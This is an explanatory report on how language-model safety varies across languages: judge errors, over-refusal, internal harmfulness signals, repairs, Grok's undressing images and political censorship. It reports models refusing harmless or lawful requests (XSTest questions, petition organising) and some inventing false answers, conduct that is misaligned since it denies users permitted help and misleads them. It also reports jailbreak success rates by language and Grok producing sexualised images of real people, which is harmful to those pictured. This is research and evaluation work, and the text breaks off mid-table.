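Developers publish some safety results when they release a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covers harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The model gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time when Anthropic ran it without standing instructions, as an outside developer might. In Anthropic's app, where standing instructions include safety guidance, the figure was 99.53%. Both tests left out the additional safeguards that Anthropic applies in production.

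Both percentages pool the seven languages, so they can't show differences between languages. For example, a model that gave harmless responses 96% of the time in six languages and 87% in the seventh would average 94.7%, almost exactly Fable 5.1's result, yet users of the seventh language would get harmful responses more than three times as often as the others. The real differences may be smaller. *Section 8*, a third party's notes on the system card for Anthropic's April 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, describes the differences between the same seven languages as minimal but gives no figures.

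The short list of languages leaves out Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese, German, Indonesian, Bengali and every language native to sub-Saharan Africa, including Swahili and Yoruba. It doesn't obviously match where Anthropic's customers are. It includes Russian and Mandarin, although Anthropic does not offer Claude in Russia or mainland China, and omits Japanese, although the company has an office in Tokyo. Perhaps Anthropic chose languages in which it expects people to misuse the model, or ones for which it could find graders. Anthropic has since released a successor to the model, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

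*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), an independent study, found that GPT-5.4-mini, a recent OpenAI model, refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of harmful requests in every tested combination of English, Spanish and Chinese. The largest difference was about two percentage points.

For the newest commercial models, then, the safety gap between major languages is probably a few points at most, but none of these three tests included a low-resource language. The *NaijaFacts* results suggest that the leading models understand Nigerian languages well, so they are unlikely to look safe in Yoruba merely because they misunderstand the requests. Someone could test in a few days whether they refuse harmful requests in Yoruba as reliably as in English, using the 400 prompts Anyanwu and colleagues plan to release.

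### Errors by judges

In the joint test, an automated judge missed about half of the unacceptable responses that one model gave in Japanese. The judge marked 41 of 400 responses as unacceptable. Japan's annotators agreed about all 41 and found another 40, so the true rate was about 20%, not 10%. If the same judge had correctly found a rate of 10% in English, it would have reported no gap between the languages when the real gap was 10 points.

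The judge's most common mistake was to rate a response as safe when it opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. In Japanese it missed some unsafe responses but never marked a safe one as unsafe, whereas in Kiswahili it sometimes did. Researchers therefore can't correct for the judge's errors by adding the same number of points to every language's score.

Human grading has problems too. Japan's annotators could see the judge's verdicts while they worked, which may have made them more likely to agree, so the real number of disagreements could be higher than 40. In South Korea, four reviewers often disagreed with each other, and the same reviewer sometimes reached a different verdict the second time.

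Refusals are even harder to count than harmful responses, partly because politeness affects how they are phrased. The models tended to avoid a blunt "I can't" in Farsi, Japanese, Korean and French, where it can sound rude. Farsi refusals often began with an explanation, and the judge usually detected a refusal only if it came first. In Japanese, the judge counted 67 refusals among the 400 responses, while the humans counted 152. A study that relied on this judge and reported only refusal rates would have shown a large gap between languages that was mostly due to politeness. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* also warns that a lower refusal rate is not in itself evidence that a model's safeguards have failed.

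*AfriGuard* (2026) tested several models in ten African languages. A standard evaluator detected few refusals of unsafe prompts in most of the languages, with Amharic and Swahili among the exceptions. The paper's own evaluator detected more, probably in part because it could process longer texts, whereas the standard one cut some of them short. Tokenisers split text in many African languages into more tokens than English text, so a length limit that hardly matters in English can cut off the end of an Amharic response, including any refusal it contains.

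### Errors from translation and averaging

Translation can change what a test measures. Microsoft's translator kept producing Mandarin when the Canadian team used it for Cantonese, and a native speaker had to correct the text heavily. The Farsi prompts were in formal language, which differs considerably from the informal language people usually use in chat. Many prompts also kept foreign names. Given a Telugu prompt about the parentage of a man in Yokohama, one model invented a film career for him, then switched to English and discussed where Reese Witherspoon was born. The answer disclosed no private information, but only because the model failed to follow the question.

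The models didn't always answer in the language of the test. One answered 50% of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and 42% entirely in Mandarin, so its Cantonese result mostly measures how safely it answers Cantonese prompts in those two languages. In one Japanese run, 62% of the responses were in English. A safe response in English, such as one that gives a suicide hotline number, may still be no use to someone who doesn't read English.

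Averages can hide differences between categories as well as between languages. In French, the two models scored within about one point of English overall, but they did 6 to 8 points better on prompts about private information and 8 to 10 points worse on jailbreaking. A French bank that wanted a chatbot to keep customers' balances secret would care much more about these differences than about the average.

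### Harmless requests that models refuse

A model can also fail speakers of a language by refusing too many harmless requests. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) compared two older open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, in English and 11 other languages. One model refused harmful requests at about the same rate in every language, but it refused 6.4% of harmless requests in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages. A test with only harmful requests would have found almost no gap between languages for that model. The other model refused too few harmful requests outside English.

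The harmless requests came from XSTest, a set of questions that sound dangerous but aren't, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Models should refuse everyday questions much less often. The XSTest questions are also hard to translate. English uses "kill" for both people and programs, but many languages use different verbs, so a literal translation can sound more violent than the original. Some of the over-refusal may therefore come from the translation.

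A combined score doesn't show whether a model's errors are mostly answers to harmful requests, which are dangerous, or refusals of harmless ones, which are annoying. Suppose researchers give two models 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. One model answers 20 of the harmful requests and refuses 5 of the harmless ones, while the other answers 5 harmful requests and refuses 20 harmless ones. Both are right 87.5% of the time.

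In most low-resource languages, small models err mainly by answering requests they should refuse. Aziz and colleagues found that the models often answered harmful requests in these languages while still answering harmless ones, so the loss of refusals was not just part of a general breakdown. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, which often refused harmless requests in Yoruba. The joint test found a milder case of excessive refusal in Farsi, where one model was more cautious about intellectual property than in English and often declined innocent questions.

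Recent commercial models rarely refuse harmless questions. *HealMed* (2026) put open-ended medical questions to four of them in nine languages, with 400 questions per language. OpenAI's older GPT-4o refused none in English, six in Swahili (1.5%), eight in Zulu (2.0%) and two in the other six languages combined. GPT-5.4 refused only two of its 3,600 questions, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash refused none. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 refused 0.34% of harmless but sensitive requests in its app and none without the app's instructions, again pooled over seven languages. If the newest models still have a safety problem in low-resource languages, it is more likely to be harmful answers than needless refusals.

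### Data and markets

Tests by Aziz and colleagues and by Shah and colleagues both found that when languages differ greatly in how much data they have, the safety gap follows the amount of data. Among languages with similar amounts of text, other factors matter too. Shah and colleagues' three resource tiers account for between 32% and 72% of the variation between languages, depending on the model. When they added language family and script, the figure rose to between 61% and 91%. Part of that rise is automatic, because with only 38 languages, almost any extra categories improve the fit.

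Nigerian Pidgin shows that closeness to English can make up for a lack of data. Anyanwu and colleagues cite research describing it as the major Nigerian language with the least support from language technology. Even so, five of their six models understood it better than Yoruba, probably because so many of its words are English. Market size can't explain the difference, since Yoruba is also a Nigerian language and many people speak both.

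The results for Japanese and Korean are harder to explain by data or markets. Both languages have plenty of text and many speakers who can afford a subscription, yet at least one model did very badly on jailbreaking in each. French has somewhat fewer pages than Japanese in Common Crawl, but jailbreaks succeeded only 8 to 10 points more often in French than in English against the two models. In Japanese, they succeeded 10 points more often than in English against one model and 37 points more often against the other. One possible reason is that safeguards learned in English carry over more easily to French, which has the same alphabet and similar grammar.

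This doesn't mean Japanese users were less safe in general. On 48 privacy prompts, one model's responses were acceptable 91.7% of the time in Japanese and 89.6% in English, a difference of one response. The test is also a weak test of the revenue explanation, because anyone can download Mistral Large and Gemma 2, so their developers probably had less to gain from pleasing Japanese users than a company that sells them subscriptions.

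The 31-point difference in Kiswahili is hard to explain by data alone or markets alone, because Google and Mistral had access to the same Kiswahili web text and much the same potential customers. One of them must have used more of that text, or trained its model's refusals in a way that carried over better to Kiswahili. The documentation for one of the two models lists only English as a supported language, but Vij and colleagues kept the results anonymous, so it is unclear whether that model was the safer one in Kiswahili.

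## Whether missing data explains the language gap

The two models differed sharply in Kiswahili, so the amount of text in a language can't be the whole explanation. The kind of data that is missing also matters. A model learns what Hausa words mean from general Hausa text, but it learns to refuse mostly from English safety examples. If it answers a harmful request in Hausa, it may have been trained on too little Hausa text to detect the harm, or it may detect the harm but have had too few Hausa safety examples to learn to refuse.

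A large developer could easily pay for a few thousand examples of refusals in Hausa, but nobody can quickly produce billions of words of new Hausa text. A shortage of either kind of data looks the same to the user, so researchers have tried to tell the two apart by examining the numbers inside the model.

### Reading a model's internal signals

A language model turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers, which researchers call activations, and passes the list through layers that each modify it. Anyone can record the activations of an open model, but normally only the developer can record those of a commercial model.

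To find a harmfulness signal, researchers give the model a few hundred harmful requests and a similar number of harmless ones. They record the activations at the end of each request, before the model starts its answer, and compute

v = average activations for harmful requests − average activations for harmless requests

They can then score any new request by multiplying each of its activations by the matching number in v and adding the results. If harmful requests tend to score higher than harmless ones, researchers say that harmfulness is decodable. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

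A refusal signal comes from a different comparison, between a model's activations when it goes on to refuse and when it goes on to comply. The two signals can differ. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026) cites earlier work by Zhao and co-authors, who found that a model can refuse a request it internally represents as harmless, or comply with one it represents as harmful.

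A model could register harm in two languages but refuse far fewer harmful requests in one of them. Suppose that in English, harmful requests score between 8 and 12, harmless ones score between 0 and 4, and the model refuses anything above 6. In Yoruba, harmful requests score between 4 and 7 and harmless ones between −1 and 3. The scores separate harmful from harmless requests perfectly in both languages (an AUC of 1), but the model refuses every harmful request in English and only a few in Yoruba. A developer could fix this without any more Yoruba text by lowering the threshold for Yoruba to 3.5.

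A signal that researchers can decode might still not affect the model's answer. To check, they strengthen the signal artificially and see whether the model refuses more often.

### Models that register harm and still comply

In June 2026, Aziz and colleagues found something close to the invented example. In each of three models (Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B), they measured the harmfulness signal in ten well-resourced languages, pooled the results into one direction, and used it to score requests in all 23 languages they studied. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages, including some in which the model refused few harmful requests. Harmful requests in low-resource languages still scored higher than harmless ones, but lower than harmful requests in well-resourced languages. Strengthening the signal restored many of the missing refusals. Low-resource languages needed a larger increase,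 and even then the models still answered some harmful requests.

Two months later, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* examined the internals of Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and the major Indian languages. The test used 100 harmful requests in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, each paired with a similar harmless one. In the middle layers, the harmfulness signal pointed in nearly the same direction in every language. Cosine similarity was about 0.95 between Indian languages and 0.90 between them and English, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. However, the signal was at least one and a half times as strong in English as in any Indian language.

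The changes that accompanied a refusal were largest in the final layers and almost unrelated to the harmfulness direction, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.10. In nearly every layer, Sarvam-30B sends each token through a few of 128 specialised subnetworks called experts. In the middle of the model, five to seven of the ten experts most closely associated with harm in English were also in the top ten for each Indian language. In the last layer, at most two were. The model seems to detect harm with components shared across languages but to produce refusals with components that differ between them. If so, refusals could fail in Tamil while working in English. The overlap is only a correlation, and the paper offers it as a possible mechanism.

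There is better evidence that the harmfulness signal can trigger refusals. When the researchers strengthened it at every step of the answer, Sarvam-30B refused 65% of the harmful requests in Indian languages that it had previously answered, and only 4% of the harmless ones. A single boost faded within about two layers and had no effect on the output. Sarvam-30B writes out its reasoning before it answers, mostly in English script even when the request is in an Indian language, so a model that answers directly may work differently.

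### Languages in which the English signal barely appears

Oppong and colleagues reached a bleaker conclusion about Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They write of an English "refusal" signal, but they calculate it from harmful and safe requests, in much the same way as Aziz and colleagues calculate harmfulness. They then made the same calculation in each African language and measured how much of the English signal it reproduced:

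retained share = (r_English · r_other) ÷ (r_English · r_English) × 100%

Here r is the difference between the average activations for harmful and safe requests in a language. A share of 100% means that harmful requests differ from safe ones along the English direction as much as they do in English. If the share is negative, harmful requests score lower than safe ones on average. The table gives the shares for literal translations.

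| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |

Only Swahili in Llama exceeds 10%. The amount of text online poorly explains the order of the languages, since Twi has much less than Swahili but retained more of the signal in two of the three models.

Cultural wording made little difference to these figures. When native speakers rewrote the requests in local terms, the retained share fell in ten of the twelve cases, but never by more than about three percentage points. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) reports a much larger test, which compared plain translations with versions that mentioned local groups, institutions and events and found a similarly mixed effect on models' answers. On one set of requests, five of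 seven models gave unsafe answers less often to the localised versions. Each version also exposed failures that the other missed, so a safety test needs both. But most of the signal in the four African languages had already been lost before native speakers added local detail.

A missing signal could mean that the model didn't understand the request. That is unlikely in at least one case, because Mistral answered a harmful request in coherent, grammatical Swahili. But it is quite likely in Amharic, where tokenisers split words into so many fragments that some models produced corrupted script. Oppong and colleagues acknowledge this problem and describe their evidence as correlational.

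*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, October 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using one larger model, Qwen2.5-14B. The model failed to refuse 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. These figures count every answer that wasn't a refusal, so some of the Bashkir and Tajik answers may have been useless. Strengthening the English signal cut the failures to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik.

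Ivanova also derived a refusal signal from each language and tested how it affected refusals in the others. The English and Belarusian signals clearly influenced refusals in nearly all the languages. The Bashkir and Tajik signals had no reliable effect, even in their own languages. On this evidence, the signal carries over only from languages in which the model already refuses fairly reliably, although earlier researchers had described it as universal. A developer who wants to improve refusals in Tajik would therefore do better to start from the English signal than from the Tajik one.

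Tajik has more native speakers than Belarusian, and its speakers can largely understand Persian, which has far more text online. But Tajik uses the Cyrillic alphabet and Persian uses the Arabic one, whereas Belarusian shares both an alphabet and much of its vocabulary with Russian. Perhaps a model's safety in one language carries over to a related language only if the two look alike in writing. This is only a guess, since the evidence covers three languages and one model.

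### A dispute over the harmless requests

Aziz and colleagues and Oppong and colleagues both tested Swahili and Amharic in models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama families, but their results conflict. In Qwen2.5, Oppong and colleagues found that harmful requests in both languages scored slightly lower than safe ones, while Aziz and colleagues found that they scored clearly higher. The groups used different requests and read different layers of Llama. Oppong and colleagues also took their signal from English alone, while Aziz and colleagues took theirs from ten languages pooled together.

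Results can depend heavily on which layer is measured. Ivanova found that the Bashkir signal resembled the English one most closely in layers 35 to 40, but she took her main measurements at layer 30. Oppong and colleagues' main figures come from layer 16, so they could leave out a signal that appears in other layers.

Balani and Panda suspect that the choice of requests affected Aziz and colleagues' results. Aziz and colleagues compared harmful commands with ordinary instructions that look nothing like them, so a classifier can separate the two groups by superficial features, without any information about harm. In Balani and Panda's version of this easy test, a classifier given only the length of each request reached an AUC of 0.69.

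They therefore built a harder test from XSTest, whose harmless questions resemble its harmful ones. They trained a classifier on the activations for English requests and applied it to translations into nine languages. The figures below are AUCs for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Language | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| French | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Arabic | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Hindi | 1.00 | 0.93 |
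| Telugu | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Swahili | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Amharic | 0.98 | 0.56 |

A second model, Aya-Expanse-8B, gave similar results. In Amharic, the almost perfect results on the easy test came mostly from recognizing something other than harm, such as wording or topic. This doesn't contradict Aziz and colleagues' main claim, which is only that a complete absence of information about harm can't explain many of the failures. But the harder test shows that the information can be much weaker than their AUCs suggest.

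Bad translation could produce the same pattern. To check for this, Balani and Panda translated the requests back into English and compared them with the originals. The Telugu and Vietnamese requests matched the originals about equally well, but the AUC fell by 0.21 in Telugu and by only 0.02 in Vietnamese. The check is imperfect because it compares strings of letters, so a translation can score well even if it loses the one verb that makes an XSTest question harmless.

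Balani and Panda also found that the AUC fell further in languages whose words the tokeniser splits into many pieces. With only nine languages, they could not separate the effect of splitting from the effect of scarce text. Hindi is an exception. Qwen2.5's tokeniser splits Hindi about as finely as Amharic, but the AUC fell much less in Hindi.

The studies mostly agree that harm can be decoded in languages with a moderate amount of text. It remained decodable in Hindi and Arabic on the hard test, and Sarvam-30B's harm signal was similar across five Indian languages even though each harmful request was paired with a closely matched harmless one. In Amharic, the signal nearly disappeared when the harmless requests resembled the harmful ones. Swahili and Telugu fell in between.

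### Repairs and their side effects

The repair that needs the fewest resources leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Aziz and colleagues set a separate threshold for each low-resource language, using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in that language, then strengthened the harmfulness signal for requests that scored above the threshold. Across three models and six languages, the average refusal rate rose from 43.9% to 67.2% for harmful requests and from 9.8% to 12.7% for harmless ones. Generating answers took about 1% to 2% longer.

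Qwen2.5-7B still confused harmful and harmless requests in Yoruba after the same repair. It refused 87.2% of harmful requests, twice as many as before, but it also refused 48.6% of harmless ones, up from 39.8%. Gemma-2-9B improved on both counts, refusing 90.4% of harmful requests (up from 66.6%) and 25.6% of harmless ones (down from 30.4%). A small model can therefore tell the two kinds of request apart in Yoruba, but changing a threshold can't help much when a model separates them poorly.

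In Sarvam-30B, the researchers found a component near the output that suppressed refusals. Halving its strength made the model refuse 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, and only one of 35 harmless ones. The model became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, with a 9% rise in perplexity, the standard measure of prediction error. A second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, had a similar internal structure, but the best repair raised its refusals by only 24 percentage points, to 59%, and stronger versions garbled the output.

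Other researchers retrained the models, which shows more directly what safety data can do. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* describes training with 2,889 examples in each of 12 European languages. It started from versions of Llama 3.1 that no longer refused reliably, so that any safety afterwards came mostly from the new training. The larger model, with 70 billion parameters, gave these shares of unsafe answers in Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian:

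| Languages in the training data | Training examples | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 2,889 | 9.1% |
| Six larger languages, including English | 17,334 | 5.2% |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 0.8% |

The extra examples alone probably don't explain this improvement. Six times as much data in larger languages cut unsafe answers by less than half, while doubling the data again by adding the six smaller languages removed most of the rest. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

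The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, showed the opposite pattern, giving fewer unsafe answers in the six smaller languages after English-only training (3.3%) than after training in all 12 (6.0%). But the English-only version often replied in the wrong language to requests in Czech, Slovak, Slovenian and some other languages, which makes even a safe answer less useful.

Safety can also carry over to languages outside the training data. Miao and colleagues translated safety examples into several languages and updated less than 1% of a model's parameters, choosing those most involved in refusing English requests. On one test of Llama-3.1-8B, unsafe answers fell from 48.6% to 1.4% in Swahili and from 40.1% to 2.1% in Bengali. On a harder test, 10.8% of Bengali answers were still unsafe, down from 49.5%. They then retrained Gemma-2-9B five times, leaving out one of Bengali, Korean, Afrikaans,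 Hungarian and Nepali each time. Unsafe answers in the omitted language still fell, from 10.1% to 3.9% on average.

Other models show much less of this transfer. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B gave unsafe answers to about 95% of harmful requests in Swahili. Seven standard training methods, using data in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, left that figure almost unchanged. Qin and colleagues propose a method that needs translated requests but no written answers. The model receives each request in both languages, reasons in English and answers in the other language. It then learns to give similar answers without seeing the English version. They found that this worked better than the standard methods and carried over to languages outside the training data.

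Neuwinger and colleagues made the largest of these datasets, with more than a million prompts in 44 languages. Hiring native speakers who can write harmful requests is expensive, and language models often refuse to translate such requests, so the team generated the data automatically from 2,500 English prompts. They paired harmful requests with similar harmless ones to limit over-refusal. The table compares their results with two of the other repairs.

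| Repair and model | Unsafe answers | Harmless requests refused | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aziz and colleagues, three models | 56.1% → 32.8% (not refused) | 9.8% → 12.7% | General knowledge: unchanged or up to 0.6 points higher |
| Miao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 24.4% → 1.0% | 6.4% → 4.0% | Maths: 40.7% → 40.9% |
| Neuwinger and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | Maths: 84.0% → 68.5% |
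| Neuwinger and colleagues, Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | Maths: 83.0% → 76.2% |
| Neuwinger and colleagues, Apertus-8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | Maths: 63.3% → 51.4% |

The rows use different tests and languages, so they can't show which repair is best. They do show that retraining can weaken a model's other abilities. Llama-3.1-8B lost more than 15 points in maths, which companies would be unlikely to accept in a product. Neuwinger and colleagues think the ordinary training examples they mixed in may have partly caused this. If so, a developer with better examples could avoid much of the loss. Their over-refusal figures are probably too high, because safety experts agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked.

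### Which data is missing

For languages such as Hindi and Belarusian, the main shortage seems to be in safety training. The models had been trained on enough general text to detect harm, and small interventions restored many of the refusals. The European experiment also suggests this, because a few thousand safety examples per language nearly closed the gap in a large model without any new general text.

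General text is probably also scarce in Amharic, Bashkir and Tajik. A developer can't calibrate a signal that is barely there, and strengthening the English signal still left more than 40% of harmful requests in Bashkir and Tajik unrefused. Safety training may also be less effective in such languages. *LSR* (2026) cites an earlier finding that it reduced harmful output by about 45% in high-resource languages but only 20% in low-resource ones. More Amharic text would help, and so might a tokeniser that keeps more Amharic words whole.

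This weakens the missing-data explanation where it is most convenient for developers. A company can reasonably claim that it can't produce a large amount of Bashkir web text, but that claim is much harder to make about a few thousand refusals in Hindi or 64 labelled examples in Swahili. If a gap remains when so little data could fix it, probably either nobody at the company looked for it or nobody thought it was worth fixing. Checking the results for each new model adds to the cost, but a large developer could still afford it.

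Developers can reasonably reply that repairs to small open models may not work in the systems they sell. Most of these experiments used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and Aziz and colleagues warn that frontier models may work differently. Commercial products also have filters around the model that may already catch some requests it fails to refuse. Companies also have to preserve a model's other abilities, while researchers can publish a repair that improves one test but makes the model worse at maths.

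Neuwinger and colleagues answer part of this reply with tests of newer open models. Across 60 languages, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B gave unsafe answers to 0.4% of translated harmful requests, against 0.5% of the English originals. It refused only 3.5% of similar harmless requests, so it wasn't just refusing everything. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B was about as safe but refused 31.8% of the harmless requests. Olmo-3.1-32B, which is larger than both, gave unsafe answers to none of the harmful requests in English but to 13.7% in translation, so size alone doesn't close the gap.

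At least one company, Alibaba, has therefore nearly eliminated the average gap in a model released for general use, without much over-refusal on that test. The result doesn't show whether Alibaba used more general text, more safety examples or both. An average over 60 languages could also hide a few in which the model is still unsafe, or seems safe because it misunderstands the requests. But the result makes it hard to blame a technical limit for a large gap in another company's new model, at least in languages that model otherwise handles well.

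## Whose cultural and political norms are enforced

Qwen3.5-27B did almost equally well across 60 languages on requests that people in most countries would call harmful. But people disagree about whether a flyer attacking the king of Thailand is harmful at all, so more safety data can't settle what a model should do with it, and neither can copyright lawsuits. The developer has to apply somebody's norms, which are not always its own.

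### Grok's pictures of real people

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit a photograph of someone to show them undressed or in a bikini. Many of the people pictured were private individuals, and some were children. The legal scholar Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

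Governments reacted quickly. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, followed by the Philippines, SpaceDaily reported. Brazil's government and federal prosecutors gave xAI 30 days to stop the chatbot from spreading fake sexualised content, according to The Herald (2026). Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced one into xAI two days later. The bans were short, and all three governments had restored access by early February after promises of better safeguards.

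xAI first limited Grok's image tools to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of pictures but also gave people a reason to subscribe. On 14 January, hours after California's announcement, it introduced two further restrictions. Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, wherever the user was. It would stop generating new pictures of that kind only in countries where they are illegal, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. xAI did not name those countries, the Cyprus Mail (2026) reported.

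News reports differed on whether the first restriction, the limit on editing, applied everywhere. An Associated Press story on PBS (2026) described it as local too. X's own statement, quoted by Storyboard18, mentions no countries and covers paying users, but it refers only to "the Grok account" on X, so it is unclear what the separate Grok app would still do.

The worldwide limit on editing photographs protects anyone whose picture is online. The limit on generating pictures from written descriptions mainly protects famous people, since they are usually the only people the model has learned to draw, and it applies only where the law prohibits such pictures. An Indonesian singer's protection from generated pictures therefore depends on where the user lives. A user in a country without such a law can generate a picture of her and send it to someone in Indonesia.

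A policy that relies on local law also adopts that law's definitions. Australia's online safety regulator concluded that the examples it reviewed involving children did not meet the country's legal threshold for child sexual abuse material, but it continued to investigate the images of adults. Laws on intimate images often require nudity, underwear or a sexual act, so they may not cover an image of someone in a bikini.

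The main European investigations have moved slowly. Ofcom was still gathering evidence in mid-October, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had narrowed the case to X's duties over illegal content and had made no provisional finding. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, British law does not let Ofcom investigate the standalone Grok service for producing illegal images.

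The European Commission had not decided its own case against X by 3 December 2026. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect that week. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another rule, because the Digital Services Act already requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. X never assessed Grok as a risk in its three annual reports under that act, and it classed the spread of child abuse material as a low risk.

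State pressure best explains why xAI retreated. Data coverage had little to do with it, since Grok understood the requests and xAI restricted them within days once it wanted to. The company's own values favored fewer restrictions. It had offered a "Spicy Mode" for racier pictures, and Vergnolle argues that xAI removed its guardrails, or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. The risk of lawsuits from California and from the people in the pictures also contributed. However, xAI changed its rules just after two countries had blocked Grok entirely, and long before any of the European cases could have led to a fine.

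### Political questions put to American, Chinese and other models

With Grok, governments wanted a developer to protect individuals. Governments can also want protection for themselves, and the clearest evidence comes from China.

Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models from 2023 and 2025. The questions covered protests, dissidents and subjects that China had blocked on Wikipedia, along with 30 less sensitive ones. They asked each question in 100 separate conversations, and tested nearly all the models in both Chinese and English. In Chinese, Baichuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time.

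Models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the developer's country mattered much more than the language. Some models gave false answers instead of refusing. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models that Pan and Xu checked.

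Two details suggest that Chinese regulation is the cause. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on the less sensitive questions, which it shouldn't have been if Chinese models were simply weaker or more cautious. And ChatGLM, which refused least of the four, was the only one released before China's rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023. But ChatGLM also came out of a university, which could explain its lower refusal rate equally well, and Pan and Xu warn that their comparison can't prove cause and effect. Chinese developers do know they are under regulatory oversight, because they must register a public service before launching it, and 611 services had been registered by November 2025, according to the think tank CEIAS.

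A comparison between developers cannot rule out the effects of other differences between them. To avoid this problem, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, gave each model the same request several times and changed only the place. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition. A third were set in Chinese cities, a third in a democracy and a third in invented towns. The table shows how often four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) and four American ones (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) refused the requests in English.

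| Setting | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| A democracy, for example the United States | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| An invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

Kimi gave detailed advice on a petition in a Canadian city, but pointed the user towards official channels when the cities were Chinese. The American models never refused requests set in a democracy but refused nearly a quarter of the same requests about China, so whatever the cause, their refusals protected the Chinese government more than the American one.

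The Chinese models also refused requests to organise others more often (59.7%) than requests to express an opinion (32.6%). The difference remained when the activity supported the government (53.7% against 23.6%). This resembles earlier findings that censors of Chinese social media tolerate a good deal of criticism but remove posts that might lead to a gathering.

The models separated criticism from mobilisation less sharply than the human censors did, however, and refused 42% of requests to criticise a government without organising anyone. But when Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify the requests instead of fulfilling them, the three that never declined the task correctly labelled political criticism as non-mobilising 95% of the time. A developer that expects to be penalised more for permitting too much than for refusing too much has little reason to use that distinction.

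Language mostly changed how the Chinese models avoided helping. In English they refused outright, but in Chinese 23% of their political answers were deflections, such as a suggestion to contact the authorities, compared with 2% in English. The difference in outright refusals between Chinese and foreign settings fell from 62 percentage points in English to about 20 in Chinese. Counting deflections as refusals closed only part of the gap between the two languages. An audit that counts only refusals will therefore make these models look more open in Chinese than they are.

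A model's overall refusal rate can hide whose norms it enforces. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked models on a broad range of subjects from July to September 2025. DeepSeek refused 2.5% of the time in English and 2.7% in Chinese, between GPT-5 (1.2%) and GPT-4.1 (3.9%). But its refusals were concentrated on subjects sensitive in China, such as the persecution of intellectuals.

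*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) tested how models answer questions about political figures in several languages. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused very often in Russian. The Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen refused most often in Arabic, and Claude and GPT refused more in Chinese than in other languages. State pressure could explain the Russian result but is unlikely to explain the Arabic one. Some of the refusals were only statements that the model had no information about the politician.

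American models also refuse more requests to criticise restrictive governments other than China's. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, tested ten models in March 2026 for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). It asked each model for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about leaders and institutions in ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey enforce laws against criticising the authorities, while Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States do not. The requests were in English and came from Australia, where none of those laws apply. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of requests about the permissive ones.

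| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
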